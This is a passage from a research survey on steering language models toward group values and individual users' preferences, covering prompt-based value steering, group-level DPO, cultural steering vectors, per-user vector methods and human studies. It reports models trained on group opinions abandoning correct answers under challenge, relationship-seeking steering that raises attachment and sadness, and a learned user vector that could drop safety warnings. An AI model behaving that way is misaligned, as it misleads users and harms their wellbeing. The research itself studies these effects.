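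Ranking is more consistent than asking a model for a number. When different models rated the same text directly, they disagreed 48% of the time about whether it supported or opposed the value, compared with 29% for ranking. Even 29% is high enough to make small differences doubtful. Each value also has its own scale, so a 5 for security doesn't mean the same emphasis as a 5 for hedonism.

VALUEFLOW steers almost entirely through prompts. The prompt describes a person who "strongly values" (+2), "slightly values" (+1), "slightly rejects" (−1) or "strongly rejects" (−2) something, or gives examples of texts that such a person agreed with. Kim and colleagues tried activation vectors only in an additional test on Qwen3-32B, one value at a time. At strengths from −10 to 10, even the largest effects were limited. Their experiments with several values at once therefore show how models combine values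 given in prompts, which may differ from how vectors combine.

The prompts requested pairs of values at (2, 2), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−2, −2). When the two values were similar, their effects were roughly additive, and changing the requested ratio changed the balance as expected. When the values were opposed, models tended to favour one. For example, when the prompt rejected both conformity and hedonism, one often fell sharply while the other fell less or rose slightly.

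Each request assigned the intensities +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2 to five values, in an order that varied between requests. The value at +2 largely determined the result. Negative intensities mostly weakened a value without making the answer oppose it. For example, when universalism was at +2 and benevolence at −2, benevolence ended up near neutral. Conformity could fall when universalism was strong, even if more conformity was requested.

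When vectors are added, steering one value also shifts related values because their directions overlap, as with economics and fairness in the earlier example. If universalism and benevolence also have a cosine of 0.6, requesting +2 for one and −2 for the other reduces each intended change by 60%. Both requests should therefore be weakened equally, but in the experiment the positive one usually had the stronger effect. The negative request may have less effect because models' ordinary answers already show concern for others. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, stayed close to their defaults even when told to strongly reject benevolence or universalism. It is also hard to write an answer that shows concern for everyone but not for friends and family.

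Conformity can fall for the opposite reason. If its cosine with universalism is −0.6, a request for +2 universalism and +1 conformity gives a projection of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 on conformity, so the stronger request more than cancels the weaker one. Universalism includes tolerance of people who live differently, and a text that defends them may seem less concerned with following social expectations, even though Schwartz's circle doesn't put the two values opposite each other. The other three requests in the prompt could also have contributed, since the experiment didn't vary universalism alone.

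The wording of a value also affects the result. On one set of questions, rejecting conformity directly left the conformity score at 4.7, while rejecting its two components, following rules and avoiding upsetting others, lowered it to −1.7. A single entry in a profile may therefore be too broad for a model to follow.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether value profiles help to predict each group's most common survey answer. Compared with prompts that only named the group, prompts with profiles raised average accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% on Qwen3-32B, from 51.2% to 55.7% on Phi-4 and from 56.8% to 59.1% on GLM-4-32B. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the profiles contained information from 5% of the survey data, which the simpler prompts lacked. On Phi-4, accuracy rose by 12.9 points for religious groups but fell by 2.8 for income groups. Income may be less closely connected with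 the values in the profile.

### Training on a group's most common answer

One can also train a model directly on a group's answers instead of describing the group by its values. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* for 13 American groups defined by political leaning, gender, education, income or marital status. They turned OpinionQA questions into conversational messages and wrote replies arguing for each answer option. In every preference pair, the preferred reply supports the group's most common answer and the rejected reply supports a different one.

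They adapted four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters using a persona prompt, training on the preferred replies alone, or DPO. Groups within a category had the same training questions and number of pairs, such as 28,170 for each political group and 13,500 for each gender. They then measured how often the model favoured the group's most common answer on new questions. The table shows averages over the four models.

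| Group | Before training | After DPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5% | 53.4% | 12.9 |
| Republicans | 34.9% | 41.7% | 6.8 |
| Women | 39.0% | 48.2% | 9.2 |
| Men | 40.8% | 43.6% | 2.8 |
| Never married | 40.3% | 49.1% | 8.8 |
| Married or with a partner | 40.0% | 44.9% | 4.9 |

The same budget helped some groups much more than others. The choice of test questions would not fully explain the differences in the table, but it could explain those between education and income groups. Zhao and colleagues don't treat unequal gains as proof of unfairness, because some groups may be less internally consistent or further from the model's original opinions. They trained each model only once, so the differences could partly reflect chance in training.

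**Effects on factual questions.** Training on opinions also affected how often models abandoned correct answers when challenged. The researchers asked 1,000 factual questions and answered each reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" After DPO, models trained for Democrats switched from a correct to an incorrect answer on 10.1% of the questions, compared with 13.1% for models trained for Republicans. The models trained for Democrats switched less often than the untrained model in all four cases. Neither the questions nor the challenge mentioned a group, so these changes are a side effect of the training on opinions.

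The group made no detectable difference when users stated a false belief from the start. In most models, the challenge also corrected enough wrong answers to raise overall accuracy, so a single accuracy score would hide the correct answers that were lost. Averaging all seven measures of sycophancy also hid changes, because opposite changes cancelled out, as they can in the average spillover of Pan and colleagues.

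Using only a group's most common answer as the preferred reply can exclude most of its members' views. Suppose that 40% of a group choose one answer, 35% a second and 25% a third. The first becomes the preferred reply in every pair, and the other two appear only as rejected replies. A model can match the group perfectly by this measure without ever giving the answers that the other 60% chose.

The procedure can also exaggerate differences between groups. If 51% of women and 49% of men choose yes, the two groups answer almost identically, but their preference pairs have opposite labels. Zhao and colleagues keep only questions on which the groups' most common answers differ, so a narrow split counts as much as a 90% to 10% one. As in the toy model of mixed labels, vectors from such data would point in nearly opposite directions because of how researchers selected the pairs.

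*Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) fits a change in activations to each OpinionQA group's full distribution of answers, including minority answers. It penalizes any difference between the model's probability for each answer and the share of the group that chose it. With the 40, 35 and 25% split above, the ideal model would give each answer with those probabilities. The method treats each group as a separate task, so its results don't show whether the changes for two groups can be added.

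### Whether group vectors can be separated

The closest test of separability is in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026). The researchers treat a country's culture as a point on the two axes of the World Values Survey and compute an average-difference vector for each axis. Their examples are 600 everyday dilemmas with two options, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. They selected these from dilemmas written by a Gemini model, so the examples are not annotations from different countries.

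They steered three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters along one axis at a time and measured the entanglement ratio, which is the movement along the other axis divided by the movement along the intended one. A ratio of 0 means the model moves only along the intended axis, and 1 means it moves equally along both. The averages were 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. A steering vector meant to make a model more secular therefore also moved it a long way towards self-expression. Adding a prompt with a profile of the target country lowered the ratio to 0.53 for Llama, but only to 0.73 and 0.74 for the other two.

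Dang and colleagues suggest the model reflects a real connection, because the two axes have a correlation of 0.474 across countries. That explains only part of the result. If the axes have comparable scales, a country one unit more secular than average would be about 0.47 units higher on self-expression, well below the 0.72 to 0.81 in the models. A correlation between countries also doesn't mean the two values go together within a country. The questions behind the axes may add to the overlap, since one axis includes attitudes to abortion and the other includes attitudes to homosexuality.

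Political steering vectors come from labelled texts rather than from groups' preferences. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) uses 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts to find a direction in individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that pass information between tokens. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) trains classifiers on left- and right-leaning prompts and uses their weights as steering vectors, one per ideological axis. Such vectors capture how people express a political position, which may differ from the answers its supporters would prefer on an unrelated question.

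None of these studies extracts vectors from different groups' annotations, such as those in OpinionQA or PRISM (the dataset of international conversations), and then adds them, so they don't show whether such vectors are separable. Zhao and colleagues come close, because each model they trained for a group has its own LoRA update, which is a task vector. On questions where groups in the same category had different most common answers, models trained with DPO chose their own group's answer 40.6% of the time, while models trained for another group chose that answer 28.0% of the time. The gap was widest for political groups (26.8 points) and narrowest for marital status (7.2 points).

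These updates are distinguishable when used alone, but each model contained only one. To test whether they combine, researchers could, for example, add the updates for Republicans and for women and compare the resulting model's answers with those of Republican women. This could fail even if the two updates are orthogonal, because Republican women may hold views that neither group's most common answers reveal. Researchers could also repeat the test with updates from randomly chosen groups of respondents, a control that Zhao and colleagues suggest for their own study, to see how much of any effect depends on the specific groups.

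## Steering vectors for individual users

Steering for a single user doesn't require a rule for combining different people's answers, but one user supplies far less data than a group does. Researchers can either compute one vector from the user's history, or use a set of named directions that all users share, such as brevity and formality, and find only a strength for each. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* takes the second approach. Once its trait vectors exist, a user can create a new personality by changing the strengths, without further training.

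### One vector or a mix of named ones

Both designs add one vector to the activation, since a weighted sum of directions is itself a vector. With the weighted sum, a user with strengths of 0.8 for brevity and −0.3 for formality can read and change either number, although changing one may also affect the other trait if the directions overlap. With a user's own vector, only the overall strength can be adjusted, so turning it down weakens all the user's preferences at once.

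A mix also needs less data, for the same reason that fitting a user's weights over shared reward directions takes few comparisons. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, estimating five strengths instead of a whole vector cuts the squared error by about 99.9%, if random differences between conversations are equally large in every direction. However, a mix can't include a preference that is missing from the list, while a user's own vector can capture it even if nobody has named it.

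### Learning one vector from a user's corrections

Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, compute a single vector from the corrections a user makes in ordinary conversations. They point out that people often discover a preference only when they see an answer they don't like, and that a user who writes terse prompts may still want long replies. The method has four steps:

1. Record the model's activations during its first reply and average them over the reply's tokens, which gives h₀.
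2. Do the same for the reply that follows feedback such as "make it shorter", which gives h₁, and take the difference d = h₁ − h₀.
3. Average d over all the user's sessions to get the user's vector v.
4. Add it to new answers at strength α.

Other versions use only the first token of each reply, or compare the first reply with the last reply in the session rather than the second.

The method assumes that a user's preferences recur across sessions, while changes of topic and factual corrections vary and so average out. But every later reply also comes after a longer conversation, and the model has had another chance to improve it. These differences recur too, so they enter every user's vector, whatever the user prefers.

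The researchers first tested the method on PrefEval, a benchmark in which a user mentions a preference, a long unrelated conversation follows, and the model then has to answer a question in line with the preference. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B.

| Task | Unsteered | α = 0.02 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the answer that fits | 78.4% | 78.5% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Writing an answer that fits | 68.8% | 71.7% | 76.4% | 76.1% |

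This shows that a vector can strengthen one stated preference. It doesn't test whether averaging over sessions finds preferences that nobody stated.

Wang and colleagues simulated 40 users by having language models role-play people from public LinkedIn profiles. Each simulated user had 60 four-round conversations on trending topics. A DeepSeek model, given the same profile, then judged pairs of answers on ten new topics. The comparisons were converted to Elo ratings, a chess system in which a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one. The best version, which used the last reply in each session and α = 0.05, raised the rating from 1364.0 to 1605.2 on Qwen3-8B and from 1341.9 to 1591.8 on Qwen3-32B. These gains imply that the judge would prefer the steered answer about 80% of the time.

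Much of this gain doesn't seem to be personal. For five of the users, the researchers tried vectors from other users. The user's own vector scored 32 to 72 points higher than these on Qwen3-8B and 37 to 105 points higher on Qwen3-32B, depending on the version and strength. Even if the best version had the largest of these advantages, another user's vector would provide about 70% of the gain on the smaller model and 58% on the larger one. These estimates are rough because the ratings come from separate sets of comparisons. Reversing the vector's sign lowered the best version's score by 240 and 282 points, but reversing a component that improves answers for everyone would also lower the score. Subtracting the average of all users' vectors, as grand-mean centring does for concepts, would show how much the personal part contributes.

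The experiment had no human participants. The LinkedIn profiles describe careers but not preferences about answers, so the simulated preferences are a model's guesses about what someone with that career would like. The judge made its own guesses from the same profile. The results therefore show that the vectors carry over to new topics, but not that they match what real people want.

The single vector also doesn't separate a user's preferences, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't apply different ones to different tasks when they conflict. Suppose a user asks for shorter answers in 60% of sessions, mostly about news, and for longer ones in the other 40%, mostly about mathematics. The averaged vector makes every answer slightly shorter, including those about mathematics. It is also slow to change because all sessions count equally. A user who changes their mind after 60 sessions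 would need about 60 more to cancel the old preference.

One could interpret such a vector by using the inverse Gram matrix to find the closest linear combination of named directions. The size of the remainder would show how much of the vector those directions fail to capture. Wang and colleagues didn't try this.

### Keeping topics out of the vector

UPSHIFT relies on averaging to remove topics. *SteerX* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead filters the user's texts before computing a vector from them. If someone has reviewed ten war films, a vector computed from the full reviews could push the model towards writing about war.

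SteerX asks how much the user's other texts help a language model to predict each token of a given text:

Δ = log P(token | other texts by the user, task) − log P(token | task)

Both terms include the task, which for a review contains the film's title, so a word that the film itself makes likely gets a low score. Suppose giving the model the user's other reviews raises the probability of "gem" from 0.5% to 2%. Then Δ = log 4, or about 1.4, and the word passes the threshold of 1 that the researchers used for reviews. If the probability of "battle" rises only from 5% to 6%, Δ is 0.18 and the word is excluded.

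The filter is better at removing the topic of a single text than a topic the user keeps returning to. If all ten reviews are about war films, the other nine also make "battle" more likely, so the word can pass the filter. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether an interest in war films counts as a preference.

A language model then turns the remaining tokens into a short description of the user's style, such as a habit of giving star ratings. Zhao and colleagues use this description to improve two earlier methods:

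- **Style vector:** the difference in activations between the user's real texts and neutral texts that the model writes for the same tasks. SteerX mixes in the difference between the description and the neutral texts.
- **Influence vector:** the difference in the model's logits with and without the user's texts in the prompt. SteerX replaces the texts with the description. This method changes the model's output scores, not its activations.

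They tested both on Amazon film reviews and Reddit posts, using the 100 users with the longest histories in each. The table shows METEOR scores, multiplied by 100, which measure how closely the generated text matches what the user wrote.

| Model and task | No history | History in prompt | Style vector | With SteerX | Influence vector | With SteerX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reviews | 19.11 | 20.90 | 20.99 | 21.40 | 21.68 | 22.38 |
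| Qwen3-8B, posts | 16.49 | 19.13 | 18.96 | 19.40 | 20.86 | 20.89 |
| Qwen3-14B, reviews | 18.84 | 21.84 | 21.99 | 21.91 | 21.84 | 22.43 |
| Qwen3-14B, posts | 19.52 | 22.21 | 21.48 | 21.54 | 22.37 | 23.29 |

SteerX helps in seven of the eight comparisons, each time by less than one point. The paper's headline figures are much larger, with improvements of up to 58% over using no history, because they average the relative gains on four measures. One of these, BLEU, starts so low that a small absolute change doubles or triples it.

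In tests on the posts, steering with the selected tokens alone worked better than steering without the selection, and turning the tokens into a description helped further. The selection also worked better than a fixed dictionary of psychologically meaningful words. These results support the filter, but the description may introduce its own confound. It describes the user's style rather than being written in it, so its difference from a neutral review also includes the general differences between descriptions of people and reviews of films.

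The experiments also measure how well the model imitates a user's own writing, which is weak evidence of what that user wants from an assistant. Someone who writes enthusiastic reviews, for example, may want sober answers.

### Choosing directions for each query

*Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single fixed vector for each user with separate directions for each past interaction. Its method, FleetPilot, retrieves the relevant directions for each new query, which avoids averaging over everything the user has done. The directions are unnamed and belong to one user, so FleetPilot does not mix shared traits.

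For each past query and its recorded reply, the method runs the same text through the model twice, once after related items from the user's own history and once after items from other users' histories. The direction is the difference in activations over the reply's tokens. The query and reply are the same in both runs, so their content cancels, but differences in the topic or length of the added items can remain.

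FleetPilot records this difference at two points in a layer, just after attention and at the output of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. For a new query, the method averages the directions from the most similar past interactions at each point and adds each average back at the same point. It adds the attention direction first, which also changes the MLP's input. The prompt still contains examples from the user's history.

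Du and colleagues tested three tasks with 200 users each: writing headlines, writing abstracts of scientific papers, and choosing the right web function for a request. Scores for the two writing tasks are ROUGE-1, a measure of single-word overlap, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Headlines | Abstracts | Web functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 14.3 | 35.0 | 60.2% |
| Best result with examples in the prompt | 16.7 | 37.7 | 84.2% |
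| Best trained adapter | 17.8 | 38.5 | 84.0% |
| Best other steering method | 17.1 | 39.5 | 85.0% |
| FleetPilot | 18.2 | 39.9 | 85.7% |

FleetPilot leads on all three tasks, but examples in the prompt account for most of the improvement. On web functions, the examples add 24 points and FleetPilot adds 1.5 more. Using both points in the layer improved scores on the two writing tasks, while on web functions the attention direction alone scored slightly higher (85.9%).

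FleetPilot also works with little data. With about six records per user, it scored 39.2 on abstracts, compared with 37.6 for the best trained adapter. A persona vector, one of the other steering methods, scored 39.1 and was slightly ahead on another overlap measure. The small gap between the two steering methods makes sense because retrieval has little to choose from in a short history. If the history contains no more records than the method retrieves, FleetPilot averages all of them.

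To test how well the methods handle changing preferences, the researchers evaluated headlines from three successive periods. FleetPilot had the highest ROUGE-1 score in each period, although another steering method beat it on a second measure in the last one. FleetPilot stores less than 1 MB per user, compared with about 18 MB for a trained adapter, and makes generation 6% to 16% slower. Users can't adjust "brevity" in this system, but they could see which past interactions shaped an answer and delete one.

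### A direction for each kind of preference

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the design with named directions. Its assistant offers help without being asked, so it has to decide when to speak as well as what to say. The paper divides preferences into five categories: scheduling, priorities between areas of life, how much the assistant may do by itself, communication style, and adaptation to the setting. All users share the category names, but each user has their own direction and strength in every category.

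The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 interactions with 1,000 simulated people, each interaction labeled with the categories that mattered in it. The weights stay fixed after that. When a user rejects or ignores a suggestion, or rates a category below 3 out of 5, the system treats the assistant's reply as a negative example and the user's written comment as a positive one. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the positive and negative examples. Repeated complaints increase the direction's strength up to a fixed limit, and the strength decays when no new feedback supports it. The assistant then adds all five directions at their current strengths.

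These directions probably overlap, because in every category the positive examples are users' comments and the negative ones are assistants' replies. Each direction therefore contains the general difference between a complaint and a reply. Suppose that this shared part and the five category-specific parts are all orthogonal to one another and equally long. Adding all five directions at equal strength then adds the shared part five times, and it makes up 83% of the squared length of the sum. Xuan and colleagues write that their method can adjust timing or autonomy without affecting unrelated aspects, but they don't report how feedback on one category changes the others.

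In the simulations, the timing score is the share of moments when the assistant correctly spoke or stayed silent, and the quality score is the average of five ratings from the simulated user. Both run from 0 to 1.

| Assistant | Timing | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.140 | 0.797 |
| Trained on replies only | 0.393 | 0.859 |
| Trained with categories | 0.817 | 0.915 |
| The same, with recent interactions in the prompt | 0.837 | 0.724 |
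| The same, with DPO for each user | 0.896 | 0.938 |
| The same, with steering for each user | 0.875 | 0.936 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the shared training. On unfamiliar activities, steering improved timing by 0.100 over the model without individual adaptation, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.004 to 0.204. Quality didn't change. On familiar activities, DPO did significantly better than steering on both measures.

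The scores also depend on which model plays the user. The timing score was 0.875 with GPT-4.1, which had also generated the training data, but only 0.404 with a Llama model and 0.546 with a Claude model. This gives reason to doubt the UPSHIFT results too, since they rely on simulated users and a single judge.

### How people respond to different strengths

Xuan and colleagues also tested their assistant with 34 people, who compared pairs of replies to everyday situations and chose the personalised one in 62% of comparisons. But the assistant had personalised those replies for simulated people the participants knew nothing about, so the result suggests that the replies were better in general, not that they fitted the participants.

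In a second study, the same people each had ten interactions with an assistant that adapted to their feedback, one that didn't, or one that alternated between the two. On average, people rated the adaptive assistant higher than the non-adaptive one for trust, comfort and satisfaction, and the alternating one generally came in between. Because each group had only about eleven people, the researchers treat these differences as descriptive.

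These participants changed the strengths indirectly, through ratings and comments. A slider would let them do it directly, and Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that users value such control. That doesn't mean users would prefer a slider to a written request. To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to give the same people both and measure how close each brings them to the answer they wanted.

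In the largest human study, researchers assigned the steering strengths instead of letting people choose them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, trained a steering vector that makes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more or less relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking model jokes, claims feelings and shows interest in the user. The researchers assigned each of 2,028 British adults one of five strengths from −1 to 1, and these participants talked with the model every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

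People found a strength of 0.5 the most engaging and liked the full strength less, so a user with a slider might settle near the middle. Attachment also peaked at 0.5. The relationship-seeking versions were more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but their lead shrank from 11 points out of 100 in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, and people never found them more helpful. The relationship-seeking versions also increased sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points and the intention to seek AI companionship by almost 6, without any measurable benefit to emotional or social health.

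This is a problem for any method that learns from immediate reactions. UPSHIFT and the category method both record what a user wants changed in the current answer, so neither can detect that the user will like the result less in a month.

### Preferences that a user should not be able to lower

Some researchers argue that personalisation needs limits. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) called for a policy framework before companies released personalised models, and warned that such models could divide society as social media feeds have. Gârbacea (2026) is more optimistic, and argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that models should learn each person's preferences but keep the same safety constraints for everyone. Gârbacea considers filter bubbles, manipulation and the hardening of existing values manageable within those constraints.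 Wang and colleagues say developers shouldn't unconditionally satisfy preferences for unwarranted confidence, sycophancy or unsafe content, even when doing so raises win rates.

The case for a limit is strongest for harmlessness, because lowering it may harm other people. The case is similar for accuracy: a user can reasonably ask for fewer caveats or a blunter tone, but a user who asks for more confidence than the evidence supports is asking the model to mislead. Relationship-seeking is a harder case, because the harm is mainly to the user and comes from raising the trait. Capping extreme settings wouldn't prevent this harm, because attachment was strongest at a moderate steering strength.

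Named directions make it easy to state a limit, such as keeping the harmlessness strength from going below zero. Such a limit can fail when directions overlap. Liang and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness vectors overlap, so a user who lowers the helpfulness strength also moves the model away from harmlessness, even if the harmlessness strength stays the same.

A stricter rule would check whether the total push points partly away from harmlessness and, if so, remove its component along the harmlessness direction. This also works for a single unnamed vector. If a user has often asked the model to leave out warnings, UPSHIFT could learn to omit them even from answers about drug doses, and nobody could tell by looking at the vector. Removing the component might prevent this, but cosines predict changes in the text poorly, so developers would still have to test the steered model on dangerous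 requests.

Adding a harmlessness vector for every user would be a weaker safeguard, since Subbiah and colleagues found that models express each preference less as more vectors are added together. Xuan and colleagues' assistant caps steering strengths, which prevents oversteering but doesn't protect any particular preference.

A limit on steering strength can at least withstand a user's instructions. Kirk and colleagues chose a steering vector over a prompt partly because participants would find the vector harder to override by typing. This protection holds only while the developer runs the model, because anyone who has the weights can run it without the limit.
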